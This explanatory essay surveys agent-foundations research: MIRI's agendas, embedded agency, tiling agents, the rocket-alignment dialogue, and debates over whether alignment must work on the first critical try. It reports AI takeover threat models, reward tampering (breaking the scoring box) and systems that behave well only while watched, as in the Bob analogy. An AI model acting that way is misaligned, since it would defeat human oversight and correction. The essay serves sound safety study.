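# What agent-foundations researchers mean by a principled understanding of alignment

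## Who these researchers are and what they want to understand

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that seeks general mathematical accounts of agents, goals and optimization. Its researchers hope these accounts will let people build very capable AI systems that do what their makers intend. The field took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, though most of the people in it now work elsewhere. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Alex Altair compares the theory they are looking for, which nobody has yet found, to Newton's *Principia* and the Church-Turing thesis. The *Principia* let people answer questions about how physical objects move, and the Church-Turing thesis gave computer scientists a precise idea of what any step-by-step procedure can and cannot compute.

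### Basic terms

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. A chess program is an agent in this sense because it looks ahead through possible moves and plays the one that leads to the best position it can find. In Altair's fuller, deliberately loose description, an agent does something like maximizing a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), and has something like a model of the world and something like a boundary with inputs and outputs. A large part of the work is replacing each "something like" with a definition.

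Optimization is the search for options that score well on some measure, and optimization pressure is how hard a process searches. Altair describes optimization more generally as steering a system's state into a small part of all the states it could be in, which covers both biological evolution and people. Altair also keeps a list of unclear cases, such as a ball rolling down a hill or a cap that keeps the water in a bottle, and expects a good definition to settle whether they count.

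In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase to describe a superintelligent system as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Soares and Fallenstein use a slightly different definition, calling a smarter-than-human system aligned when it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

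Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which engineers train rather than write line by line like ordinary software. Each network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs the network on examples or tasks, scores the output, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that improves the score, usually by gradient descent. After enough repetitions the network may write code or prove theorems, but its makers cannot tell from these numbers why it behaves as it does. Interpretability research tries to find the reasons by studying the network's internal workings.

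MIRI (2018) explains the worry about building systems this way by comparing it with evolution. Natural selection pushed hard for the spread of genes, but the brains it produced pursue things that were only correlated with spreading genes, such as sweet food. Gradient descent could likewise produce a system whose inner aims differ from the objective its makers trained it on. Greater intelligence would not necessarily fix this. Soares and Fallenstein observe that people understand what sex evolved for and use contraceptives anyway, so a system that works out what its makers intended may still not pursue it. The comparison shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often training will produce one.

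### MIRI's 2014 agenda

*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), by the institute's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call the alignment problem. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in existential risk and in better reasoning, and began agent foundations research in 2013.

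The field takes its name from the agenda that Soares and Fallenstein wrote for MIRI in December 2014. In an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI said it was renaming the agenda "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda then in preparation. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct it, since early systems will inevitably contain mistakes.

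Soares and Fallenstein argue that extensive testing, plus a gut feeling that a system's good behaviour will carry over to the real world, is not enough. Their first example is a circuit that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. Bird and Layzell had used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to design an oscillator. The winning design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this design. A superintelligent system would have far more such options, which its programmers had neither encountered nor imagined.

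They also ask for a "formal understanding", by which they mean understanding precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve and precisely why this particular system should be expected to solve it. Researchers can start work on stating the problem now, but knowledge of the particular system has to wait until someone builds it.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described an idealized solution, which is to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the end. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who knows the ideal procedure can judge whether a practical shortcut approximates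 it. Without that knowledge, it would be hard to justify confidence in the shortcut.

Agent-foundations researchers concede that theory does not always come first. They write that systems made of poorly understood heuristics might even reach superintelligence, but that people would be unlikely to succeed in aligning such systems afterwards. Neural networks have since become very capable without such a theory. The main dispute between these researchers and the rest of the field is still whether the pessimism about aligning them is right.

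### Embedded agency

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019), gives the most developed statement of what the theory would have to explain. It starts with an easy case, a player called Alexei at a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

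Marcus Hutter's AIXI already provides a good mathematical theory of agents like Alexei. AIXI is an idealized agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate. It gives a program of length $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler worlds count for more. It discards the programs that do not match what it has observed and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the rest. Under some assumptions, it provably does reasonably well in any computable environment. However, no computer could run it, and the theory places the agent outside the world it acts on.

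Emmy, the second character, lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no screen and controller to mark where she ends, she is smaller than her world and so cannot hold an exact model of it, she can reason about and alter herself, and she consists of the same stuff as everything around her. Any real AI system is in her position. Demski and Garrabrant sort the resulting difficulties under four heads, which they regard as views of a single problem:

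- Decision theory is the problem of what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself one more fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models are the problem of how an agent can usefully model a world much larger than itself.
- Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can build a successor more intelligent than itself and be right to trust it.
- Subsystem alignment is the problem of how an agent can avoid having parts that work at cross purposes with it or with one another.

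A small puzzle, the five-and-ten problem, gives an idea of how basic the trouble is. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. The usual recipe is to work out how much money to expect given each action and then pick the larger amount. Suppose, however, that the agent knows its own program well enough to know which bill it will take. The other action then has probability zero, and the formula for the probability of an outcome $B$ given that action $A$ becomes

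$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \wedge A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0},$$

which is undefined.

Agents that reason by proof do worse. One such agent searches for a proof about what each action would bring, and takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more. If it could prove the sentence "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing", it would take the five. The sentence would then be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five, so letting it think for longer does not help.

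People offered a choice between five dollars and ten manage to take the ten, but Demski and Garrabrant complain that no one can give an exact, general account of how people get this right. An engineer could fairly reply that working systems get by without such a theory. That reply is less convincing to someone who wants to predict how a system will behave once it can reason about its own workings.

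### From open research to policy

By the time *Embedded Agency* appeared, MIRI had shifted much of its effort to other work. In November 2018 it announced that it would no longer publish research results by default, and described this newer work only in outline. Its staff were building software to test their intuitions and looking for new foundations for optimization that could replace gradient descent and be transparent from the start. The purpose was still "deconfusion", MIRI's word for reaching the point where one can think about a topic without repeatedly talking nonsense. Demski, who worked there through this period, later criticized the secrecy in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). Demski wrote that secret research is slower because it lacks the feedback that open research gets, and that it was never clear what was supposed to happen if the institute did find something good enough.

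In December 2020 Soares wrote that the newer work had "largely failed", and MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research in 2020 and 2021. In 2023 the institute moved to policy and public communication. It explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that it had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop frontier AI development for a long while. In mid-2024 it closed its Agent Foundations team. A staff member wrote in the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that the institute's leaders didn't have enough hope in that research to keep supporting it, but that he or she was glad the work existed.

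MIRI continued to demand understanding after it stopped funding most of the research. Bourgon wants the halt to last until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, has changed drastically. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current technical understanding. The call for a halt thus depends on the same judgement as the 2014 agenda, with less optimism about the schedule. The public campaign continues. In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien marked the anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by giving away a thousand copies (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026).

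### Who carries on

A few individuals and small groups now do this research. When the team closed, Demski planned to continue working on tiling agents, the study of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties. The hard part is trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself, whose actions one cannot predict in detail.

John Wentworth and David Lorell work on a plan that Wentworth updates about once a year. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, they first want to clear up enough confusion about agency and abstraction to make interpretability work reliably in new conditions. They would then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and point the AI's own search at it. Of the researchers discussed here, they have the most direct use for trained neural networks, but they still need the theory first.

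Altair and Alfred Harwood lead a group called Dovetail, which has funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. In *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* (2025), the group advertised for mathematicians to join a team of roughly four to six under the two leaders. One result holds that general agents must contain models of their world, and a Dovetail fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, has been extending it to cases where the world is only partly visible, according to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*. The group was recruiting again in April 2026, according to a notice from the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026). By contrast, a network set up to support several former MIRI researchers received only small grants.

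The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in 2026 with Adam Tauman Kalai, formerly of OpenAI. They argue that testing finds failures but cannot establish that an important class of failures is absent. They want precise definitions of safety and mechanisms with provable guarantees under stated assumptions, as cryptographers have for encryption. Their aims resemble those of the 2014 agenda, but they come from outside the MIRI tradition and put more emphasis on building mechanisms than on defining what an agent is.

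### What would count as principled understanding

None of these researchers has officially defined "principled understanding", and their aims differ. Altair notes that some work out what an ideal agent should do, while others try to say which systems are agents, or how to design agents that are safe or limited in principle. Altair uses proofs to understand how systems behave, not to make AI provably safe.

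Four requirements recur in the writings of agent-foundations researchers. The understanding should be free of basic confusion, so that people can state the problem coherently. It should supply robust formal definitions, which still capture the intended concept when something optimizes hard for them. Its laws should hold in the superintelligent limit, where a system's abilities far exceed those of its makers and of every system they could safely test. And it should let people design a system, not only examine one that training has already produced. This list is a reconstruction, since no one in the field has put the four together as a single standard. A researcher may care a great deal about one of them and little about another.

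## The rocket analogy and the removal of confusion

In his dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), published on MIRI's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why confusion has to be removed first. The dialogue is set in a world that has aircraft and cannons but not calculus or Newton's laws, and where people still think the Sun circles the Earth. Alfonso, a sceptic, questions Beth about her work at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which has the same initials as the real MIRI.

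Alfonso has heard that evil spirits may take over future "spaceplanes". Beth says that this isn't her worry. He then guesses that she wants fins to keep a craft stable in high winds, and next that she fears the wrong people will build one. Beth answers that it makes no difference who launches the rocket, because nobody knows how to aim one at the Moon. She suspects that a rocket pointed straight at the Moon will end up somewhere else. She can't prove this, because her institute can't yet do realistic calculations. But the drastically simplified calculations it can do suggest that pointing the rocket at the Moon won't get it there, and real-world complications would hardly make aiming easier.

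Beth's colleagues spend their time on two odd-looking problems: how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the Earth, and how to add up a great many tiny vectors. Alfonso objects that no one will ever reach the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but she uses cannons because people have had good mathematics for them since the sixteenth century, whereas they can't even prove that a realistic rocket won't fly around the Earth in a perfect square.

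Yudkowsky leaves most of the correspondences for the reader to work out. They run roughly as follows:

| In the dialogue | In alignment research |
|---|---|
| Spirits that possess spaceplanes | AI that turns evil, as in news stories |
| Fins for high winds | Making present-day systems more robust |
| A detailed map of the Moon | Working out exactly what people value |
| A cannonball that circles the Earth ("tiling positions") | An agent that builds successors with its own goal ("tiling agents") |
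| Adding up tiny vectors ("logical undiscreteness") | Giving sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical claims ("logical uncertainty") |
| Fins that stop working high up | Corrections that stop working on a very capable system |

### The cannonball worked out

The answer Beth is missing is short. Suppose a cannon fires a ball horizontally at speed $v$ from the surface of a smooth, airless Earth of radius $R$. In a short time $t$ the ball drops $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ below the straight line it started along, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. It also travels a distance $vt$, over which the round Earth curves away from the same line by about $(vt)^2/2R$. The ball keeps its height if the two drops are equal:

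$$\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2 = \frac{v^2t^2}{2R}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \sqrt{gR}.$$

With $g = 9.81$ m/s² and $R = 6{,}371$ km, this comes to about 7.9 km/s. In its first second the ball falls 4.9 metres, and the ground 7.9 km further on is 4.9 metres lower. The ball is then at the same height above the ground as when it started, so it keeps going and returns to the cannon after about 84 minutes.

Leaving the Earth for good takes more speed. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and the energy needed to get away completely, per kilogram, is

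$$\int_R^\infty \frac{gR^2}{r^2}\,dr = gR.$$

Setting the ball's kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}v^2$, equal to $gR$ gives an escape speed of $\sqrt{2gR}$, or about 11.2 km/s.

These formulas confirm Beth's suspicion that a gunner who points straight at the Moon will miss. A ball that just reaches the Moon's distance has to leave at about 11.1 km/s and takes about five days to get there. In that time the Moon moves through roughly 65 degrees of its orbit, more than a hundred times its own width in the sky.

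An engineer learns from this that a craft in orbit needs no wings or engine to stay up, because it keeps falling around the Earth without hitting it. The engineer also learns that the craft must reach 7.9 km/s. Tank guns fire at less than 2 km/s, so guns are too slow. A rocket can gain a speed of $u\ln(m_0/m_1)$, where $u$ is the speed of its exhaust and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are its mass with and without fuel. If the exhaust leaves at 3 km/s, the rocket must weigh about 14 times as much full as empty to reach 7.9 km/s.

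The calculation leaves out nearly everything an engineer would need to build a real rocket. Air would destroy a cannonball at that speed near the ground, and a rocket needs more than another kilometre per second to make up for drag and gravity on the way up. The formulas also don't cover how to make the engine, steer the craft or land it gently.

### Tiling agents and logical uncertainty

Yudkowsky had described the real counterpart of the cannonball problem, called the tiling problem, two years earlier in a Stanford talk published as MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016). In his example, Gandhi does not want anyone to commit murder, so he refuses a pill that would make him a murderer because he can foresee the murders. The tiling problem is to write down an agent that does this formally. The agent should be able to replace its own code with better code and, because of its goal, choose code that pursues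 the same goal, like one tile laid after another.

A tic-tac-toe program could do this by checking its successor's reply to every possible move, but Yudkowsky calls that cheating. The successor would have to be far simpler than the program checking it, but the purpose is to build something smarter. People can't predict the moves of a chess program that plays much better than they do, but they can predict that it will win. The agent needs that kind of confidence in its successor.

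MIRI's first attempt used formal logic. The agent would act only on what it could prove, and it wanted a successor that did the same. To trust the successor, it had to accept that whatever the successor proves is true. But if both use the same axioms, this is a claim about the agent's own proofs, and by Löb's theorem no consistent system can prove that claim in general. The same theorem causes the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem. Yudkowsky thought the obstacle was silly and that a textbook from two centuries in the future would resolve it in one line. In MIRI's 2018 account of its new research, Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem while working on something else.

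The tiny vectors stand for calculus. Beth's colleagues know how a rocket's acceleration changes and want to know where it will be. They cut the flight into short steps, multiply the velocity in each step by its length in time, add up the results, and notice that the total settles down as the steps get shorter:

$$\sum_i v(t_i)\,\Delta t \;\longrightarrow\; \int v(t)\,dt.$$

The missing tool in alignment research is a theory of logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Someone who can't compute the $10^{100}$th digit of π would put the chance that it is a 7 at one in ten, but the theory allows only 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of π. Every real machine has computations it cannot finish, so the standard theory of rational agents does not strictly describe any of them. MIRI's best-known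 result in this area, logical induction, is a procedure for assigning probabilities to logical claims like this one, and MIRI calls it only a partial answer.

Alfonso complains that no pilot will ever miss the Moon for lack of enough tiny vectors. Beth never thought one would, but without calculus her colleagues can discuss only rockets that fly in straight lines, and they keep getting stuck there. MIRI's researchers likewise wanted a way to talk about machines that reason with limited time, although they did not imagine an AI causing a disaster because it misjudged a digit of π.

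### How much Beth promises

Alfonso suspects that Beth wants a trajectory so exact that nobody would have to steer. Beth replies that nobody can predict every gust on the way up and that no theorem makes a fact about the physical world certain. But she says that if someone could prove that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, engineers might add steering jets and get there in practice. She puts the present chance of success at about 0% and wants to raise it above that, rather than from 99% to 100%.

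She also wants claims precise enough to be shown wrong. When she tells designers that a rocket pointed at the Moon may miss, they show her a huge flowchart of gears and rudders and say that theirs won't. If the design were simple and definite, someone could show a case where it doesn't do what the designer expects, and the designer could change it. I think this is her most modest argument, and it would hold even if the rest of the analogy failed.

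Beth's claim about the odds is much stronger. She gives roughly no chance to a plan with plausible parts that nobody has refuted, and perhaps 85% to one that looks certain to work in good conditions. Most technology is more forgiving. For example, engineers built useful steam engines for a century before anyone worked out thermodynamics. Such a large gap between the two odds makes sense only if almost every course misses and nobody can correct a bad course later. Beth suspects that fins may stop working at high altitude, so that a pilot could adjust a good course but not rescue a bad one. Much of her pessimism depends on this suspicion, but she offers little support for it.

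### When failing an easy problem is a warning

Beth works on the cannonball problem because she thinks anyone who could land a rocket softly on the Moon would find it easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it. If she is right that everyone who can do the hard task can do the easy one, then people who fail the easy one can't yet do the hard one. Solving the easy one doesn't show that someone can do the hard one, since a person who has calculated the cannonball's orbital speed of 7.9 km/s may have no idea how to build an engine.

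Soares had already turned this into a way of choosing research problems in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), one of MIRI's fundraising posts. He asks what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". In his main example, a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, some robotic factories and the single goal of making as much diamond as possible.

With that much computing power, the programmer could already get top marks from a box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. The program would essentially be a scaled-down AIXI, with the box as its environment and the score as its reward. It would never have to look inside the programs it uses as hypotheses, because the score comes out as a number. (The box has to be indestructible, or the best plan may be to break it open and fix the score.)

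The program isn't given a score for diamond, so it must search its own model of the world for carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms and count them. It must also keep counting the right things after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program this even by brute force. According to Yudkowsky's talk, MIRI distinguishes in the same way between problems that people could solve with unlimited computing power, which need faster algorithms, and problems that they couldn't solve even then, which they are confused about.

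The premise can fail if people can acquire an ability without a theory of it. Someone can catch a ball without being able to write down its path, and MIRI points out that evolution produced human intelligence with no model of what it was doing. In the comments under the 2015 post, Soares expected that a programmer from the future could explain how to set up a machine that builds a many-levelled model of the world. He also raised the possibility that the programmer would not know either, and would say that it was just a big neural net trained for a long time. The second possibility is roughly what happened, so failure on the simple problems was poor evidence about whether people could build capable systems. MIRI holds that it is still good evidence about whether they can choose what those systems pursue, since training may produce ability without producing the intended goal.

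An idealization can also create the difficulty it seems to reveal. Jacob Cannell, a commenter on MIRI's post, argued that assuming unlimited computing power leads people to extrapolate the world far into the future, where it becomes so complicated that no one can say what to value in it. Soares replied that one can leave the extra power unused, but Cannell meant that the assumption leads researchers to look in the wrong place. Another commenter suggested that the diamond puzzle arises from imagining an AI with one true model of the world. On this view, a real system would switch between coarse and fine models as needed, and its builders would have to link these models anyway to make it work.

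In *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, Alex Turner cautions that simplifying does not help with a problem that makes no clear sense to begin with, such as free will, and that a researcher must not assume away all of the difficulty. Turner had been trying to define an AI's "impact" on the world so that a system could avoid having too much of it. Assuming infinite computing power or a perfect model of the world did not help, but the answer became almost trivial once Turner assumed a complete formula for human preferences: a bad impact is one that leaves people less able to get what they want. The difficulty was that nobody has such a formula, and Turner tried to get around it by penalizing changes in the AI's ability to achieve a whole range of goals.

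The cannonball does well on all these counts. Every route to the Moon involves moving under gravity, removing the air makes the problem easier, and the question has a definite answer. But this is clear only to people who already know the physics, and Beth admits that the cannonball may not matter.

### Deconfusion

Beth wants what Soares calls deconfusion, which he explains in MIRI's 2018 post mainly by example. At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity is still infinity, because subtracting infinity from both sides seems to make eight equal zero.

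Georg Cantor's work in the nineteenth century cleared this up. Two collections have the same size if their members pair off exactly. If eight new objects are added to the front of the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, the longer list still pairs off with the old one, so the addition is correct. But taking an infinite collection away from another can leave nothing, eight things or infinitely many, depending on which members are removed. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single value, so the subtraction is not allowed. By the age of twenty, Soares no longer made the mistake that the best mathematicians of 1700 had made. He was no better a mathematician than they were, but he could learn a result that someone else had already worked out.

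His second example is electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of effects by following an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and condensed them into a few lines of mathematics, which others could use without sharing Faraday's intuition. Soares thinks fields start to build quickly and properly after this step.

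The example also counts in favour of experiment. Faraday's laboratory work came before Maxwell's equations, and the equations predicted electromagnetic waves, which Heinrich Hertz produced about twenty years later. MIRI had less to check its ideas against. It conceded in 2018 that people would have to judge its progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

Soares thought that the field had made some progress since 1998, when even serious people said that one could simply unplug a dangerous AI, or that the economy was already superintelligent. He was still confused about other things, including what reasoning about the world consists of. A chess program seems safe partly because it reasons about a chessboard and not about the world. But ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about the world while believing in forest spirits and knowing no physics, so the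 distinction is hard to draw. Soares argues that nobody can state the part of the alignment problem that depends on this distinction until someone can draw it precisely.

### Four accounts of how the work could help

It is still not obvious how being less confused would make an AI system safer. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that supporters of agent foundations had given several different answers, often without separating them:

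- Incidental utility is the claim that the research teaches people something useful for safety, whether or not it is the best thing to work on. Wei Dai, for example, thinks that decision theory can reveal ways in which an AI's decision procedure might fail. Dai nevertheless stopped working on it, partly out of concern that such research could speed up AI more than it helps safety.
- Deconfusion is the claim that people who understand agency better will be better at foreseeing and fixing failures, and that alignment is hopeless without this. It doesn't require a finished theory. Critics answer that work on machine learning also removes confusion, and Rohin Shah doubts that an imprecise theory can help, because too many steps separate it from a working system.
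- Precise specification is the claim that researchers can find a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up. Abram Demski expects this to be possible eventually. Daniel Dewey replied that AIXI is already very exact and does not seem to have been any use for real systems.
- Prediction is the claim that a theory could tell people roughly what any agent will do, including one that came out of a training process nobody understands. John Wentworth is working towards this. He compares it to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists calculate things that they could never work out in practice from the laws governing each particle.

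Rice and Manheim use logical notation to express the difference between precise specification and prediction. Let $P(x)$ mean that people can understand and predict how the AI system $x$ will act. Precise specification needs a theory that makes $P(x)$ true for at least one advanced system ($\exists x\,P(x)$), while prediction needs a theory that makes it true for every such system ($\forall x\,P(x)$).

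Agent-foundations researchers cite the rocket dialogue in support of deconfusion, and Beth's claims fit that use. She puts the chance of success without such work near zero, but she does not promise a complete theory. Her example, however, is Newton's mechanics, which applies to every cannonball and rocket, whoever built it. That is the kind of theory needed for prediction. Readers may be convinced by how well Newton's theory worked, even though Beth argues only that people should be less confused. Whether agents obey laws like Newton's is a separate dispute.

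### Objections to the analogy

Real rocketry needed a great deal besides mechanics. Newton's *Principia* provided a theory of trajectories in 1687, but in 1900 people still lacked powerful liquid fuels that did not explode at random, light metals in quantity, and materials that could survive the heat. Beth expects the aiming problem to take the most total time, but in real history it was solved first. Her defenders can answer that she calls the theory necessary but never says it is sufficient, and that in AI the engineering has come first, so theory could well be the missing part. But someone in 1800 who wanted to reach the Moon would not have known which sciences to advance, and would have been wrong to discourage the chemists. Rice and Manheim report that most people in the debate see value in pursuing several approaches.

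The Moon is also unusually easy to specify as a target, since everyone can see it and agree on where it is. Nobody can write down what people value in a form that a machine could use. The diamond example partly answers this objection by showing that aiming is still a problem even when the goal is simple. But it also shows a weakness in the analogy, because the Moon has a position in the same space as the rocket, while "diamond" has no fixed place in an AI's model of the world. Mechanics also gives the engineer a speed and an angle to set, whereas a theory of rational agents might describe how any agent pursues its goal without showing anyone how to choose that goal.

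Quintin Pope rejects such comparisons in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, arguing that machine learning is unlike rocket science or computer security and that raising a child is a closer parallel to training a network. He says that parents don't look for hostile attacks as a security expert would, and that a network in training has no adversary trying to break it. Yudkowsky partly agrees about the adversary. In MIRI's version of the talk, he says that an AI's code is not an adversary if everything goes right. But he worries that a very capable system puts so much optimization pressure on its own design that parts that held up before may break. Neither comparison can settle whether that will happen.

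The most serious gap in the dialogue is that Beth never explains why people can't launch a few rockets, watch them miss and learn from it. NASA did this with its Ranger Moon probes. The first six, launched between 1961 and 1964, all failed even though their builders knew Newton's laws, but NASA could recover from those failures, and the seventh probe sent back pictures. Yudkowsky supplies the missing premise in the talk, where he compares an advanced AI to a space probe that accepts software updates until a fault cuts them off, after which no one can repair it. The dialogue explains what theoretical work is for, but the case for doing that work before anyone builds such a system depends on whether people could recover from the first serious failure.

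## What it means for understanding to hold in the superintelligent limit

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list on MIRI's website of reasons to expect smarter-than-human AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't recover from the first serious failure of a very capable system. Points 3 and 10 to 15 together make this argument about what people can learn from weaker systems. People can safely test only systems too weak to defeat them. The first system strong enough to do so will run in different conditions, and some problems will appear only there. A pattern seen in weaker systems therefore gives little assurance unless someone knows why it holds.

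Yudkowsky would accept a powerful system with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people. He isn't asking for certainty, or for a machine that shares human values exactly. He also thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

### Only one try

The first critical try is the first time anyone runs a system able to cause an irreversible catastrophe. *AGI Ruin* ties this to what the system can do rather than to a test score. Its examples include a system that can reach the internet without permission and pay someone to assemble dangerous nanotechnology, and one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. People can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but if the first system this capable is misaligned, nobody will survive to learn from the mistake.

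Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, answered Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the much stronger claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Researchers already have small models of alignment failures to experiment on, and standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet, so a good deal of ordinary trial and error is possible. Christiano worries more about institutions, because companies can sell useful AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time.

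Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence. He denies ever holding the stronger claim. He expects people to learn from earlier systems but doubts they will learn enough. One of his examples is the Mars Observer, which NASA launched in 1992. Its builders knew the relevant physics, had flown other probes and could test the hardware on the ground. They lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. Their best guess was that propellant had seeped past a valve during eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted.

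Like the Ranger failures, the example also counts against relying on theory, because NASA had the kind of knowledge that agent-foundations researchers want and still lost the probe.

Several people who replied to *Irretrievability* thought the remaining disagreement was about how much of what people learn from weaker AI will carry over to stronger AI. Sam Marks expects work with weaker systems to change the probability of catastrophe substantially, but added that nothing in the essay would settle how much. Evidence from space probes can't settle it either, because the answer depends on how AI systems change as they become more capable.

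It may also be hard to tell which try is the critical one. If people hand alignment research over to AI systems, the critical try could be the handover itself, the first moment when those systems could seize control by acting together, or the superintelligence they later build.

### Whether gradual progress helps

The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that there is a single point of no return. His *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* discusses an image from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which people climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where it is. Barak says that experience with AI so far doesn't look like this, and that the book dwells on accidents while leaving out the reactors and spacecraft that worked.

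Defenders of the book reply that even if progress is continuous, people still go from failures they can observe to one that kills them. *Contra Collier on IABIED* adds that the argument doesn't require a sudden explosion of intelligence, because the AIs in the book's own scenario can't improve themselves much.

Even if progress is smooth, some system will be the first that could win, but smooth progress reduces how far people have to extrapolate. If the last safe system is almost as capable as the first dangerous one, most of what engineers know about the first system will probably apply to the second. This is Christiano's main reply to the claim of a drastic shift. Developers keep training their systems as capability increases, so they don't have to align a weak system and then hope that its alignment survives a large jump in capability.

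What an AI system can get away with can change abruptly even if its ability grows smoothly. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book. Suppose a country is considering making a man called Bob its dictator, and first tests him as the pretend dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so he has never had the chance to order an army to intimidate parliament.

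Researchers could try to fool an AI into believing that it has such a chance. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system researchers can fool is less capable than the one they are worried about. Being told about a weapon is also different from having built one.

### What carries over and what doesn't

In late 2021, Rohin Shah told Yudkowsky that a change of conditions doesn't always matter, since a robot trained to drive only blue cars would drive red ones perfectly well. He saw no particular reason to think that an AI trained on human judgements in safe situations would be safe when used in dangerous ones, but no strong reason to think it would be unsafe either.

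Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic because he expects that once abilities generalize far, they will generalize further than alignment. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that a system with false beliefs about how things work makes bad predictions, and training repairs whatever produced them. The same repair improves its predictions about many other things. But a system with the wrong goal may do exactly what its makers want throughout training, so nothing in training corrects the goal. Many different goals would produce the same behaviour in the training situations but different behaviour elsewhere.

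This is a reason to expect an asymmetry, but it doesn't show how large the asymmetry is. Many wrong goals fit the training examples, but that doesn't make training likely to find one of them. Many wrong rules for recognizing cats also fit any collection of cat pictures, yet trained networks recognize new cats. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this objection in an essay from late 2025, written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He notes that fairly simple training has produced models that follow instructions in many situations they never met in training. He thinks people who count chatbots' strange outbursts as evidence that alignment is hard should also count their good behaviour as evidence that alignment is easier.

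That evidence comes almost entirely from situations in which the model could not have taken over anything. It gives some support to Christiano's picture, in which people always extrapolate by a small amount, but it provides little information about Bob.

Yudkowsky also doubts that people can avoid the shift by practising on safe tasks. In point 11 of *AGI Ruin*, he argues that no one can run a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, so a system that succeeds at this must generalize far beyond its training. Christiano instead expects developers to train systems on small tasks with quick feedback, and large groups of people and AIs to combine these skills in big projects. This could keep each task familiar, though the project as a whole may be new.

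### Problems that appear late

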